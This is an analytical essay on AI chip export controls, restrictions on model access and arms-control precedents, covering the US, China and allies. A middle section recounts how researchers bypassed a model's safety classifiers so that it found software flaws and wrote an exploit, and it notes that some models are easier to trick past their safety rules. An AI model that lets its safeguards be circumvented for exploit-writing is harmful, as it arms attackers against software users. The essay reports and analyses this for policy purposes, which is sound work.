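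A country can have far less compute than the leader and still be only a short time behind, because compute grows so fast. If each country's supply tripled every year, a country with a sixth of the leader's compute would be about 20 months behind, and one with a twelfth would be only about 27 months behind. Chinese laboratories shorten the delay further by getting more out of each chip and by training on the answers of American models, which is called distillation.

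The controls caused only part of the compute gap, because Chinese companies also have much less money to spend. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone. With free trade in chips, Chinese firms would have bought more, but they would probably still have been well behind. Chan nevertheless concludes that the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term.

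### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

Rhodium Group estimates how the compute gap would change under two American policies. Under the transactional policy, President Trump makes deals with China, and Chinese firms rent compute from the big American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the government stops smuggling and unregulated rental and withdraws the H200 licences. Under both policies, the gap also depends on how well China increases its own chip production.

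| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

If American policy does not affect Chinese chip production, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead whether that production grows slowly or quickly. But critics argue that the controls stimulate production. If they are right, and strict enforcement turns slow growth into quick growth, the United States would have a fivefold lead in 2030, the same lead as under the transactional policy with slow growth.

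Even on the critics' assumption, strict enforcement leaves the United States no worse off by 2030 and gives it a much larger lead in 2027. The critics' case is stronger after 2030, when China would have a large chip industry that no American rule could shut down. The 2027 lead might give the United States a decisive advantage if AI soon begins to build its own successors, but a temporary lead matters less if progress is gradual.

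Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two policies is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. China would then keep pursuing self-reliance while the United States gave up part of its lead. Some supporters of strict enforcement also see a large lead as necessary for slowing AI development.

### What China planned before the controls

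China's chip ambitions are much older than the American rules. Its two largest contract chipmakers, Hua Hong and SMIC, were founded in the 1990s and 2000, respectively. In 2014 the government set a goal of leading the world in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. It backed the plan with a $26.1 billion state fund, according to *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*, a report by the investment firm Contrary Research. In 2017 the government followed with a national plan to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, science and government.

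Those plans are a better baseline than anything from 2020 or 2021, because by then China could already have been responding to the restrictions on Huawei and EUV machines. They show that the 2022 controls did not create China's ambition to lead or its state funding.

Chan argues that the American measures against Huawei, and then the rules of 2022 and 2023, "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese government, which made self-sufficiency a higher priority and extended it to the whole supply chain. Chan calls the result a "Manhattan Project-like program". Huawei now coordinates a network of factories and equipment makers, and the government supports companies that build the machines China can't import. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, though commercial use is probably years away. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" against the controls.

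The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, so few developers had reason to adapt their software to a weaker Huawei chip. By 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41 per cent of the market, and Huawei made about half of those. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate the AI server market.

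The dates therefore support a limited version of the racing claim, in which the controls intensified an existing programme. They don't show by how much, because the 2014 goal would have required much more spending before 2030 even without US chip controls.

### Which responses amount to racing?

China has responded to the controls in four main ways, and only some of them fit the racing claim.

The clearest increase in effort is China's push to replace foreign chips with its own. Chinese factories are trying to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years, according to reports Chan cites. China is racing to make chips because it can't buy better ones. This would speed up Chinese AI only if domestic production eventually gave developers more compute than trade would have, and Huawei's output is still far too small for that.

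**Efficiency** gains could speed up AI sooner. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and built R1 on it. Both use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the model, which reduces computation. DeepSeek later found a way to identify which earlier words are relevant that needs less computation, and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, developed another. Chinese laboratories also store a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory but can make the answers worse if they use too few.

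R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 with a fraction of the compute. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explained that some people concluded from this that chip controls rested on a false assumption, because a country could compete at the frontier without huge amounts of hardware. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, replied that a country with more compute can run more of the experiments that lead to efficiency gains and apply those gains at a larger scale. It expected the gap in capability to widen. So far, the gap in compute has remained large but Chinese models have stayed close behind, and neither side has been clearly right.

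Chan thinks Chinese laboratories focused so heavily on efficiency largely because they had to, though a lack of money also played a part. This is probably the best evidence that the controls improved Chinese AI in any respect, but it doesn't show that they improved it overall, since the same engineers might have built better models with more chips. DeepSeek and others also publish their methods, which American companies can use on far more hardware.

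China has used retaliation as a form of bargaining. In 2024 it banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it restricted some rare earths, and in October it greatly expanded those controls. It then suspended many of the measures under a deal between Trump and President Xi Jinping. Retaliation made the US government shelve the ownership rule, so China may have got more American technology this way than it would have by racing.

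China's reaction to the November 2026 rule was restrained. On 17 November its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that the previous week, before the rule appeared, China had extended its suspension of the newer rare earth controls by two months. A week after the threat, it extended its suspension of export controls on strategic metals until 27 January 2027, but kept its ban on exports for American military use, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reported that Beijing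 was waiting to see how the US government enforced the rule, and that Xi wanted stable relations before a party congress in 2027.

China's refusal to buy American chips is also partly retaliation. Its second purpose is to reserve the home market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors, which hurts Chinese developers who need compute now.

Focusing on deployment may take China away from the race that worries people most, the race to build artificial general intelligence. Chan says Chinese policymakers are less interested in that than in putting AI into factories, cars, phones and robots. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The compute shortage encourages this approach, but the approach also suits China's strengths in manufacturing, and the 2017 plan already favoured practical uses. Some of this technology could serve the armed forces, so China could fall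 behind in frontier models and still compete in an arms race in drones.

There is less evidence about whether the controls made China less careful. Chan reports that American government tests found Chinese models easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules. A laboratory might skimp on safety testing because of a chip shortage, commercial competition or weak regulation, and the test results don't show which is responsible.

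### The two readings

Feith thinks the controls have worked, but that poor enforcement has made them less effective. Controls on things China can't replace, such as EUV machines, have held for years. When Chinese companies have kept up, they have often relied on smuggled chips, rented compute or distillation, which the United States could restrict further.

This explanation fits the chip figures well. It is less convincing on models, because Chan thinks that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese laboratories have made real innovations. Better enforcement would increase the compute gap, but some of the methods that kept Chinese models close would still work.

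*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, gives the critics' view that American officials turned a reasonable worry about the misuse of AI into a campaign against one country. It says the controls cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked restrictions on minerals and made it harder to agree on safety rules, and that officials ignored the benefits AI could bring to Chinese patients and scientists. It also warns that if each government believes the first to reach artificial general intelligence will dominate, Beijing might attack data centres or move against Taiwan when it thinks an American company is close.

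The essay is right that officials defending the controls seldom consider what Chinese civilians lose. Its claim that China's leading AI companies have little or no connection with the armed forces is too strong. Feith cites a Reuters report that Super Micro's buyers included two universities close to the Chinese military. The essay's warning about Taiwan could prove right, but nothing China has done since the essay appeared confirms it. After the November rule, China threatened countermeasures but extended the suspension of its metals ban by two months.

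Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes the narrower argument that tighter controls would speed up China's move to self-reliance and that the United States would lose the chance to keep China dependent on American compute, according to Rhodium Group's summary. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since it once supplied nearly the whole Chinese market. Anthropic, which supports tighter controls, also has a commercial interest because it competes with Chinese laboratories.

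The H200 episode is the nearest thing to a test of Huang's argument. The United States relaxed its control on the chip in December 2025. If China had simply been reacting to denial, it should have bought H200s and eased its push for self-reliance. A purely opportunistic China should also have bought them, but kept pushing. None had arrived by April 2026, and the push for self-reliance continued. Feith suggests that Beijing wanted to make its laboratories use Huawei's chips, or that buyers were holding out for Blackwells or already had better chips through other routes.

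China may also have learned not to depend on American permission. The United States had blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later, so a Chinese company that planned around the H200 had good reason to fear another reversal. If China did learn this, Huang may be right that controls encouraged self-reliance but wrong that selling chips now would restore China's dependence. BeiDou and Galileo likewise continued after the original fear of losing GPS had eased.

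Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls. It might have bought millions of Nvidia chips and overtaken American laboratories. Or its government might have protected Huawei anyway, as it supported other industries that faced no embargo. The most helpful records, such as internal budgets and the leadership's reasons for changing them, are secret. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* reports critics' complaint that the controls lack clearly defined or measurable security gains. Without such a measure, supporters can't show how much the extra months have improved security.

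China's response to the November rule should be easier to measure than its response to the 2022 rules, because Huawei published its chip plans two months before the rule appeared. If the rule spurs Chinese production, Huawei and its suppliers should exceed those plans in 2027 and 2028, after allowing for any change in their access to foreign machines. If they only meet the plans, the rule probably added little to an effort already under way.

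## Restricted access to AI models and its effect on use

A chip embargo mainly affects people who build AI, while limits on finished models affect the far larger number who use it. Model limits are therefore a more direct test of the claim that national control delays beneficial use. The United States has announced two such limits since January 2025 and withdrawn both. China proposed its own in October 2026.

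### The diffusion rule

The diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier included Japan and Britain but only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Poland and Romania were in the middle tier, along with India, Israel and most other countries. Each middle-tier country could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027, although small orders did not count towards this limit and approved data-centre companies could import more.

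Companies would also have needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, to most countries. The rule exempted open-weight models and let people abroad keep using closed ones over the internet, so an office worker in Warsaw would have noticed little at first. The burden would have fallen on middle-tier countries that wanted large data centres of their own.

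CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that these countries might gradually move away from American technology and build a modest AI industry of their own. The exemption also gave them a reason to favour open models, because the weight controls did not apply to a model trained on American chips if its developer published it.

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule had downgraded friendly countries to second-tier status. The main limits never applied, so their effect on use is unknown.

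### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the US government went from voluntary reviews to a ban in ten days. On 2 June President Trump signed a version of the AI order he had called off in May. The order set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models. Kerry (2026) reports in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that negotiations had cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

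A week later, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use AI to find and fix software flaws.

Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary about it. About a day later, on 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to tell Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

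The government has said little publicly about its reasons. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic, the other party to the dispute, has given a fuller account of the government's concern. It says officials had learned that Amazon's method made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them.

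There was a serious worry behind the restrictions. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards added. If those safeguards failed completely, any Fable 5 customer could have Mythos 5's abilities.

Anthropic replied that they had not failed completely. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and already known, and said that perfect resistance to such tricks was probably impossible for any developer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that in Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that the company tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit.

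Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But its claim is specific enough for other researchers to check, and if it is right, the order did not keep foreign attackers from getting anything that Amazon's method had revealed. Even so, Fable 5 may not have been safe to sell. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and a government might reasonably want to act before then.

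The order also had a doubtful legal basis. A foreigner who uses a model on an American server never receives the software, so export law may not apply. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. Rasser notes that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models could be used, and that some people would see the June order as retaliation. Rasser's own objection is that, whatever the motive, the government had no trusted way to evaluate Amazon's report and no legal option between doing nothing and a near-total ban.

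Anthropic found a narrower remedy by training a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. OpenAI was also cautious with its next model, GPT-5.6, which it first offered as a limited preview.

### What the shutdown cost

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed online. For eighteen days, most users lost only what Fable 5 did better than the next best model.

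Some people lost more than that. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses interrupted mid-task, and Legion filed a lawsuit. These are anecdotes, and Anthropic, Kerry and Rasser describe the disruption without estimating lost revenue, delayed research or the number of attacks that defenders failed to stop. The episode is therefore good evidence that a government can cut off legitimate users by accident, but it provides little evidence of how much harm this does.

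A short interruption could matter most in cyber defence. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and leaving a flaw unpatched for two more weeks gives attackers longer to find it. However, the order also took Fable 5 away from any attackers using it. The net effect depends on which side had better alternatives. The partners could still use Anthropic's earlier models.

The fix may inconvenience users more than the outage did. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, although it gives no figure. Those requests go to an older model. This is a small nuisance, but it affects many programmers and continued after 30 June.

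The order also makes it harder to plan ahead. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that American developers' flagship products "can be suspended with little warning". A foreign hospital that wants to build a service on an American model now has to pay for a backup or accept the risk of losing the service. Some hospitals may wait instead, and nobody would record this as an effect of the order.

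### What allies said and what they had already planned

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. As with Britain's atomic bomb, many of the plans for independence attributed to the cutoff predate it.

India approved about $1.25 billion for a national AI programme in March 2024, and Canada promised C$2 billion for domestic computing power a month later. Both decisions came before the diffusion rule, so they cannot have been responses to it. In February 2025, a month after the rule, the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres. These figures are promises rather than money spent, and most of the European money is expected to come from private investors.

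Kerry reports that 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. That total appeared on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, so governments must have begun nearly all of the projects before the order. The total measures demand for sovereignty that already existed, and is weak evidence of how much the order added. Better evidence would be new budgets passed after June, or public bodies cancelling American contracts.

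Kerry saw a similar reaction in 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary and Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, called for a European internet. The EU's highest court later struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Kerry thinks the Anthropic order has revived the same distrust by treating allies as adversaries.

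Despite this distrust, Europeans kept buying American services because they were better or cheaper. According to the market research firm Synergy Research Group, European companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to about 15 per cent in 2022.

Customers may find it easier to leave an AI model than a cloud provider, because many programs can switch models with modest changes. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) argues that if Washington blocks legitimate foreign customers, they will turn to competitors, who will then improve faster because they have more users and feedback. Jamison accepts controls on military capabilities and hostile governments, but wants everyone else to become dependent on American AI. But a foreign government that recently watched the June shutdown might see that dependence as the problem.

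On 16 July Moonshot released a plausible competitor, Kimi K3, which took first place from Fable 5 within a day on a popular leaderboard for building web interfaces, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The Nightly reported that Moonshot then stopped accepting new subscribers so it could keep serving existing ones. A shortage of computing power can limit a Chinese company's own sales abroad, but because Kimi K3's weights are public, foreign firms with enough chips can run the model themselves.

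Chinese models were popular well before the June order. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Low prices and open weights are enough to explain most of this popularity.

### Is China closing its own models?

Chinese models are an alternative for other countries only as long as China allows access to them. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* relayed a Reuters report from July that China's commerce ministry had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. The options covered open and closed models and went as far as banning public release. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* described a wider set of possible controls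 that included chip designs.

The proposal China published on 16 October was milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to an existing list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The table combines the ministry's explanation with details from Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) and Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

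| What a company wants to do | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Export a model trained on China's "core data" | Banned |
| Export AI that writes and alters malicious code by itself | Banned |
| Export a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with 2 trillion parameters, or among the world's ten best | Licence |
| Export advanced agents or AI chip designs | Licence |
| Publish the weights of a new model on the restricted list | Automatic licence |
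| Let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or their own software | No control |
| Share technology that is already public | No control |

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, so a new model of that size would need a licence before Moonshot could publish it. The commerce ministry says automatic licences would be almost immediate.

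If the ministry keeps its word, most foreign users will notice no difference. They could keep using Chinese chatbots and the models they have already downloaded, which nobody can withdraw. If the ministry ever stopped approving releases automatically, the main losers would be organisations that want to run the newest Chinese models on their own computers, for instance to keep medical records private. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can.

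Others expect it to go further. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) two weeks before the proposal, forecast that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download. Later in October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treated the proposal as a possible turn away from open weights and considered what that would mean for countries seeking AI sovereignty.

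Companies have kept releasing models so far. Exporters have had to register some transfers since the day of the proposal. According to a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, quoted by Stan, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week and could publish models and license them abroad. On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

That release is evidence against an immediate closure, but it doesn't refute Fedasiuk's forecast about where Chinese policy is heading. The public could still comment on the proposal until 15 November, and a company expecting stricter rules would have had good reason to publish early. A better test will be whether the ministry approves a Chinese model that is clearly the best in the world.

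Open releases could also end for commercial reasons. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) estimates that training a frontier open-weight model costs around $200 million, which a company can't easily recover by giving the model away. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs thinks Chinese laboratories could start charging cloud companies that host their models. If foreigners lose free access because of such charges, neither government's controls would be the cause.

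### Was Beijing copying Washington?

The order of events gives a mixed answer.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Proposes to control closed weights above 10²⁶ operations | |
| May 2025 | Announces the rule's withdrawal | |
| 27 April 2026 | | Prohibits Meta's purchase of Manus |
| 12 June 2026 | Bars foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
| 30 June 2026 | Lifts that order | |
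| Early July 2026 | | News emerges of talks on model controls |
| 16 October 2026 | | Publishes its proposal |

Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and later moved to Singapore. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*, a law firm's guide, describes the April decision as the first prohibition China's foreign investment review office had disclosed. Officials considered where the company's technology came from rather than where the company was now legally based. So seven weeks before the June order, China was already trying to avoid losing AI companies.

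The talks on model controls are harder to interpret. They took place over roughly the month before Reuters reported them in early July, so they may have started just before or just after the order.

The form of China's proposal looks partly borrowed. Its computing threshold is the same as the diffusion rule's, and in published answers to reporters the commerce ministry said that it had followed common international practice and that all major economies had some kind of export controls. But like the diffusion rule, which Washington withdrew, the proposal would control where weights go and leave ordinary use alone, whereas the June order stopped foreigners from using the models at all. China would also require a licence for new open-weight models, which the diffusion rule exempted.

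China has kept a list of controlled technologies since 2001 and has used it before to resist American pressure. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China expanded the list to include the kind of algorithm that recommends videos, which gave Beijing a say in any deal. China can therefore use controls to respond to American policy without copying it.

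China also has its own reasons to restrict open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that President Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014, and that China's 2023 rules on generative AI give the two equal emphasis. In a July 2026 speech, Xi encouraged open-source AI and called for systems to monitor its dangers. People who quoted only his encouragement expected Beijing to tolerate any release.

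China's most specific worry is hacking. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that models such as Mythos had alarmed Beijing by showing how AI could strengthen cyberattacks, and that Chinese companies were trying to build their own versions. This fear came from what an American model could do, and would have existed even if Washington had let everyone use it. Beijing also has a protective motive. A Chinese professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the export control list would stop other countries from "cherry-picking" Chinese technology while they restricted China's research.

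China probably borrowed some American methods, mostly for its own reasons. This gives limited support to the claim that national control fuels an arms race. The attempts to copy Mythos are a form of racing, but the American model prompted them, and the article doesn't connect them to the June order. The export proposal would not improve Chinese models.

### What keeps people from using AI

Most people who don't use AI could do so without breaking any export rule. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that about one in six people worldwide had used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The share among working-age people was 25 per cent in richer countries and 14 per cent in poorer ones. The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 64 per cent. The United States ranked 24th with 28 per cent, although people there had access to nearly every leading model.

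The gaps in AI use between European countries are similarly large. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 42 per cent of Danish companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with 5 per cent of Romanian ones. Companies in both countries could buy the same American models. European companies that had considered AI and decided against it most often cited a lack of expertise.

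Many people lack the internet access or electricity they would need to use AI models. About 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union, and nearly 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home. A subscription of $20 a month, which is trivial for an American programmer, is also a large expense for a Nigerian student. In its September 2025 study of its own users, Anthropic found that a country with 1 per cent higher income per person had about 0.7 per cent more use of its Claude models per person. This doesn't isolate the effect of price, because richer countries also tend to have more education, internet access and office work.

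China is the best example of a large country without official access to ChatGPT or Claude. Its internet authority counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. Microsoft's estimate for China is much lower, so the number is doubtful, but Chinese users clearly found substitutes. Chinese censorship would keep many American services out even if the US government and the companies allowed them in.

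These comparisons make the delay claim look weak for ordinary use. They are less informative about the most advanced work, because a survey counts someone asking a free chatbot for a recipe the same as a laboratory using hundreds of agents to search for drugs. A ban on the best model would barely change the number of users but could delay the laboratory's work by months. The figures also predate the June order.

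Access to model weights can help remove language barriers. If a commercial model works badly in Thai or Punjabi, local developers can improve an open-weight model with their own data, but they have far less freedom to adapt a closed one. Singapore's national AI programme has done this for Southeast Asian languages, using Alibaba's Qwen as a base for one of its models. Free models also reach people who can't pay. Microsoft estimated that use of DeepSeek was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions.

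Poorer countries would therefore lose the most if China stopped releasing open weights and nobody replaced them. An essay in Lawfare questions how much independence the weights provide, because they are useless without data centres, software and skilled staff. It compares them with the subsidised Chinese telecoms equipment of twenty years ago. Ethiopia came to depend on one Chinese supplier and regained some bargaining power only years later, with the help of a second Chinese supplier. Open weights are still safer than a service that a foreign government can switch off overnight, but a country that can't run them gains little from them.

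### Does national power come from the lead or from wide use?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computers, is the one that spreads it through its whole economy, even if another country has it first or invents more of it. These technologies improve many industries, but this takes decades because factories have to change their machines, schools have to train people, and companies have to reorganise their work.

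Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. Britain did well in the first because it had many mechanics who could install and adapt machinery across industries. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through its factories. In the 1980s Japan's strength in consumer electronics and memory chips made it seem about to overtake the United States, but American universities trained far more software engineers and American companies used computers more widely.

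In each case, the successful country had a broad supply of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors. Ding also argues that people overestimate China's technological power because they focus on its patents and leading firms and overlook how slowly many of its businesses adopt new technology.

If Ding is right about AI, Washington gains little lasting power by keeping its best model from a rival for six months. It loses something when it interrupts AI use at home, as it did in June 2026. The Danish and Romanian figures suggest that training would do more for adoption than either government's decisions about model access. China's official strategy of putting AI into factories and public services is close to what Ding would recommend.

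But supporters of chip controls can use the same argument. Wide use takes a great deal of computing power, as Moonshot found when it had to turn new subscribers away. If the contest is mainly about deployment, as Fedasiuk told the Washington Post, restricting chips may work better than restricting access to models.

Ding's theory is also based on three historical cases in which technologies took decades to spread. Rivals had time to copy an invention, so being first gave no permanent advantage. A short lead could matter more with AI, because none of the earlier technologies could improve itself or disable an enemy's defences.

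### The case for staged access

Wide adoption is also the wrong measure for a tool that can break into computer networks, because one attacker is enough to cause serious harm. This is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, in which the developer first gives the model to organisations that maintain important software, so they can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. The developer then gives the public a version with safeguards and relaxes the limits as the danger falls.

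The delay can benefit people who never get early access. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Kenya is safer as soon as it installs the update. When Anthropic launched the programme in April 2026, it said an earlier version of Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. That is the company's own count, and the number of flaws developers repaired before attackers found them matters more.

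Fixing widely used products does not protect software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system. That software needs separate testing, and a government outside the programme can't use the best model to do it. Foreign diplomats complained to Kerry that Glasswing was at first open only to American participants. Giving only American defenders a head start leaves allies exposed in the meantime and is a poor way to keep their trust.

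Staged access and the June order differ most in how they choose who gets the model. Glasswing's partners must be trusted and have defensive work to do. The order used nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone meets either condition. If Anthropic had been able to tell users apart by nationality, the order would have excluded a security engineer at a German bank but not an American criminal. Rules that apply to dangerous uses, whoever the user is, avoid that problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) make a related argument that the United States can't stop the spread of frontier AI with export controls, but can regulate it better at home without stifling competition.

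Anthropic has proposed judging how serious a safeguard failure is by scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on at least the first criterion. A company that loses sales from a high score should not be the only one doing the scoring, so the proposal is more convincing if the government or another independent body can also run the tests.

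Any head start is also temporary. Jamison reports that a Chinese model released in June may already match Mythos on cybersecurity. If a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model a few months later, attackers will have it even if the first developer still restricts access to its own, and nobody can recall published weights. CNAS says China faces this problem too, since an open model that passes a badly designed safety test could spread worldwide before anyone noticed the mistake.

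Moonshot tried to reduce this danger without limiting who could download its model. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the new one is still much more capable of hacking, and the change gave defenders no extra time.

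For now, delayed release is one of the few ways to give defenders that time. It protects more people if developers include allied defenders from the start and say in advance when access will widen. In June the government, rather than developers, controlled the timetable. When it lifted the order on 30 June, some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other American partners and its foreign ones.

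## The record of cooperative and distributed governance

Even if national control does harm, the alternatives could be worse. In cooperative governance, several states share rules, institutions or projects, while in distributed governance, many states, firms and institutions each hold some of the capability and authority. Governments and scientists have tried versions of both with other technologies, so both can be judged, like national control, by whether rivals raced less and whether useful work spread.

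### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. It checks that countries which gave up the bomb under the Non-Proliferation Treaty don't divert nuclear material from civil plants. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and leave seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. They aim to notice the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb.

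For years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly checked what countries declared. After the Gulf War in 1991, they found that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited. The Additional Protocol of 1997 lets them go to undeclared places and test dust for traces of uranium, but only in countries that accept it. In 1992, their samples suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. This didn't stop the programme, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

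The treaty also set no limit on the arsenals of countries that already had the bomb. The world's stock of warheads grew from about 38,000 in 1970, when the treaty took effect, to about 70,000 in 1986. The regime kept most countries from building nuclear weapons but did not slow the United States and the Soviet Union. That is a discouraging precedent for AI, where the two leading countries are the main worry.

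### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention is the hardest case for anyone who favours restraint. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, and the United States destroyed its stocks. It then joined Britain and the Soviet Union in sponsoring the convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and banned making or keeping such weapons but did not provide for inspections.

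The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From 1974 it built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. By the late 1980s, the programme's military and supposedly civilian parts together employed perhaps 60,000 people. One factory in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production.

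In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts suspected a leak but couldn't prove it, because a weapons plant and a vaccine plant use much the same equipment. The best information came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme.

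American restraint therefore failed to produce Soviet restraint for almost twenty years. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme of their own. Neither side could check. The United States came to no harm by trusting the treaty because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, which was part of Nixon's reason for giving up biological ones. If a secret AI programme could produce a decisive military advantage, a single undetected violation would be much more dangerous than Biopreparat.

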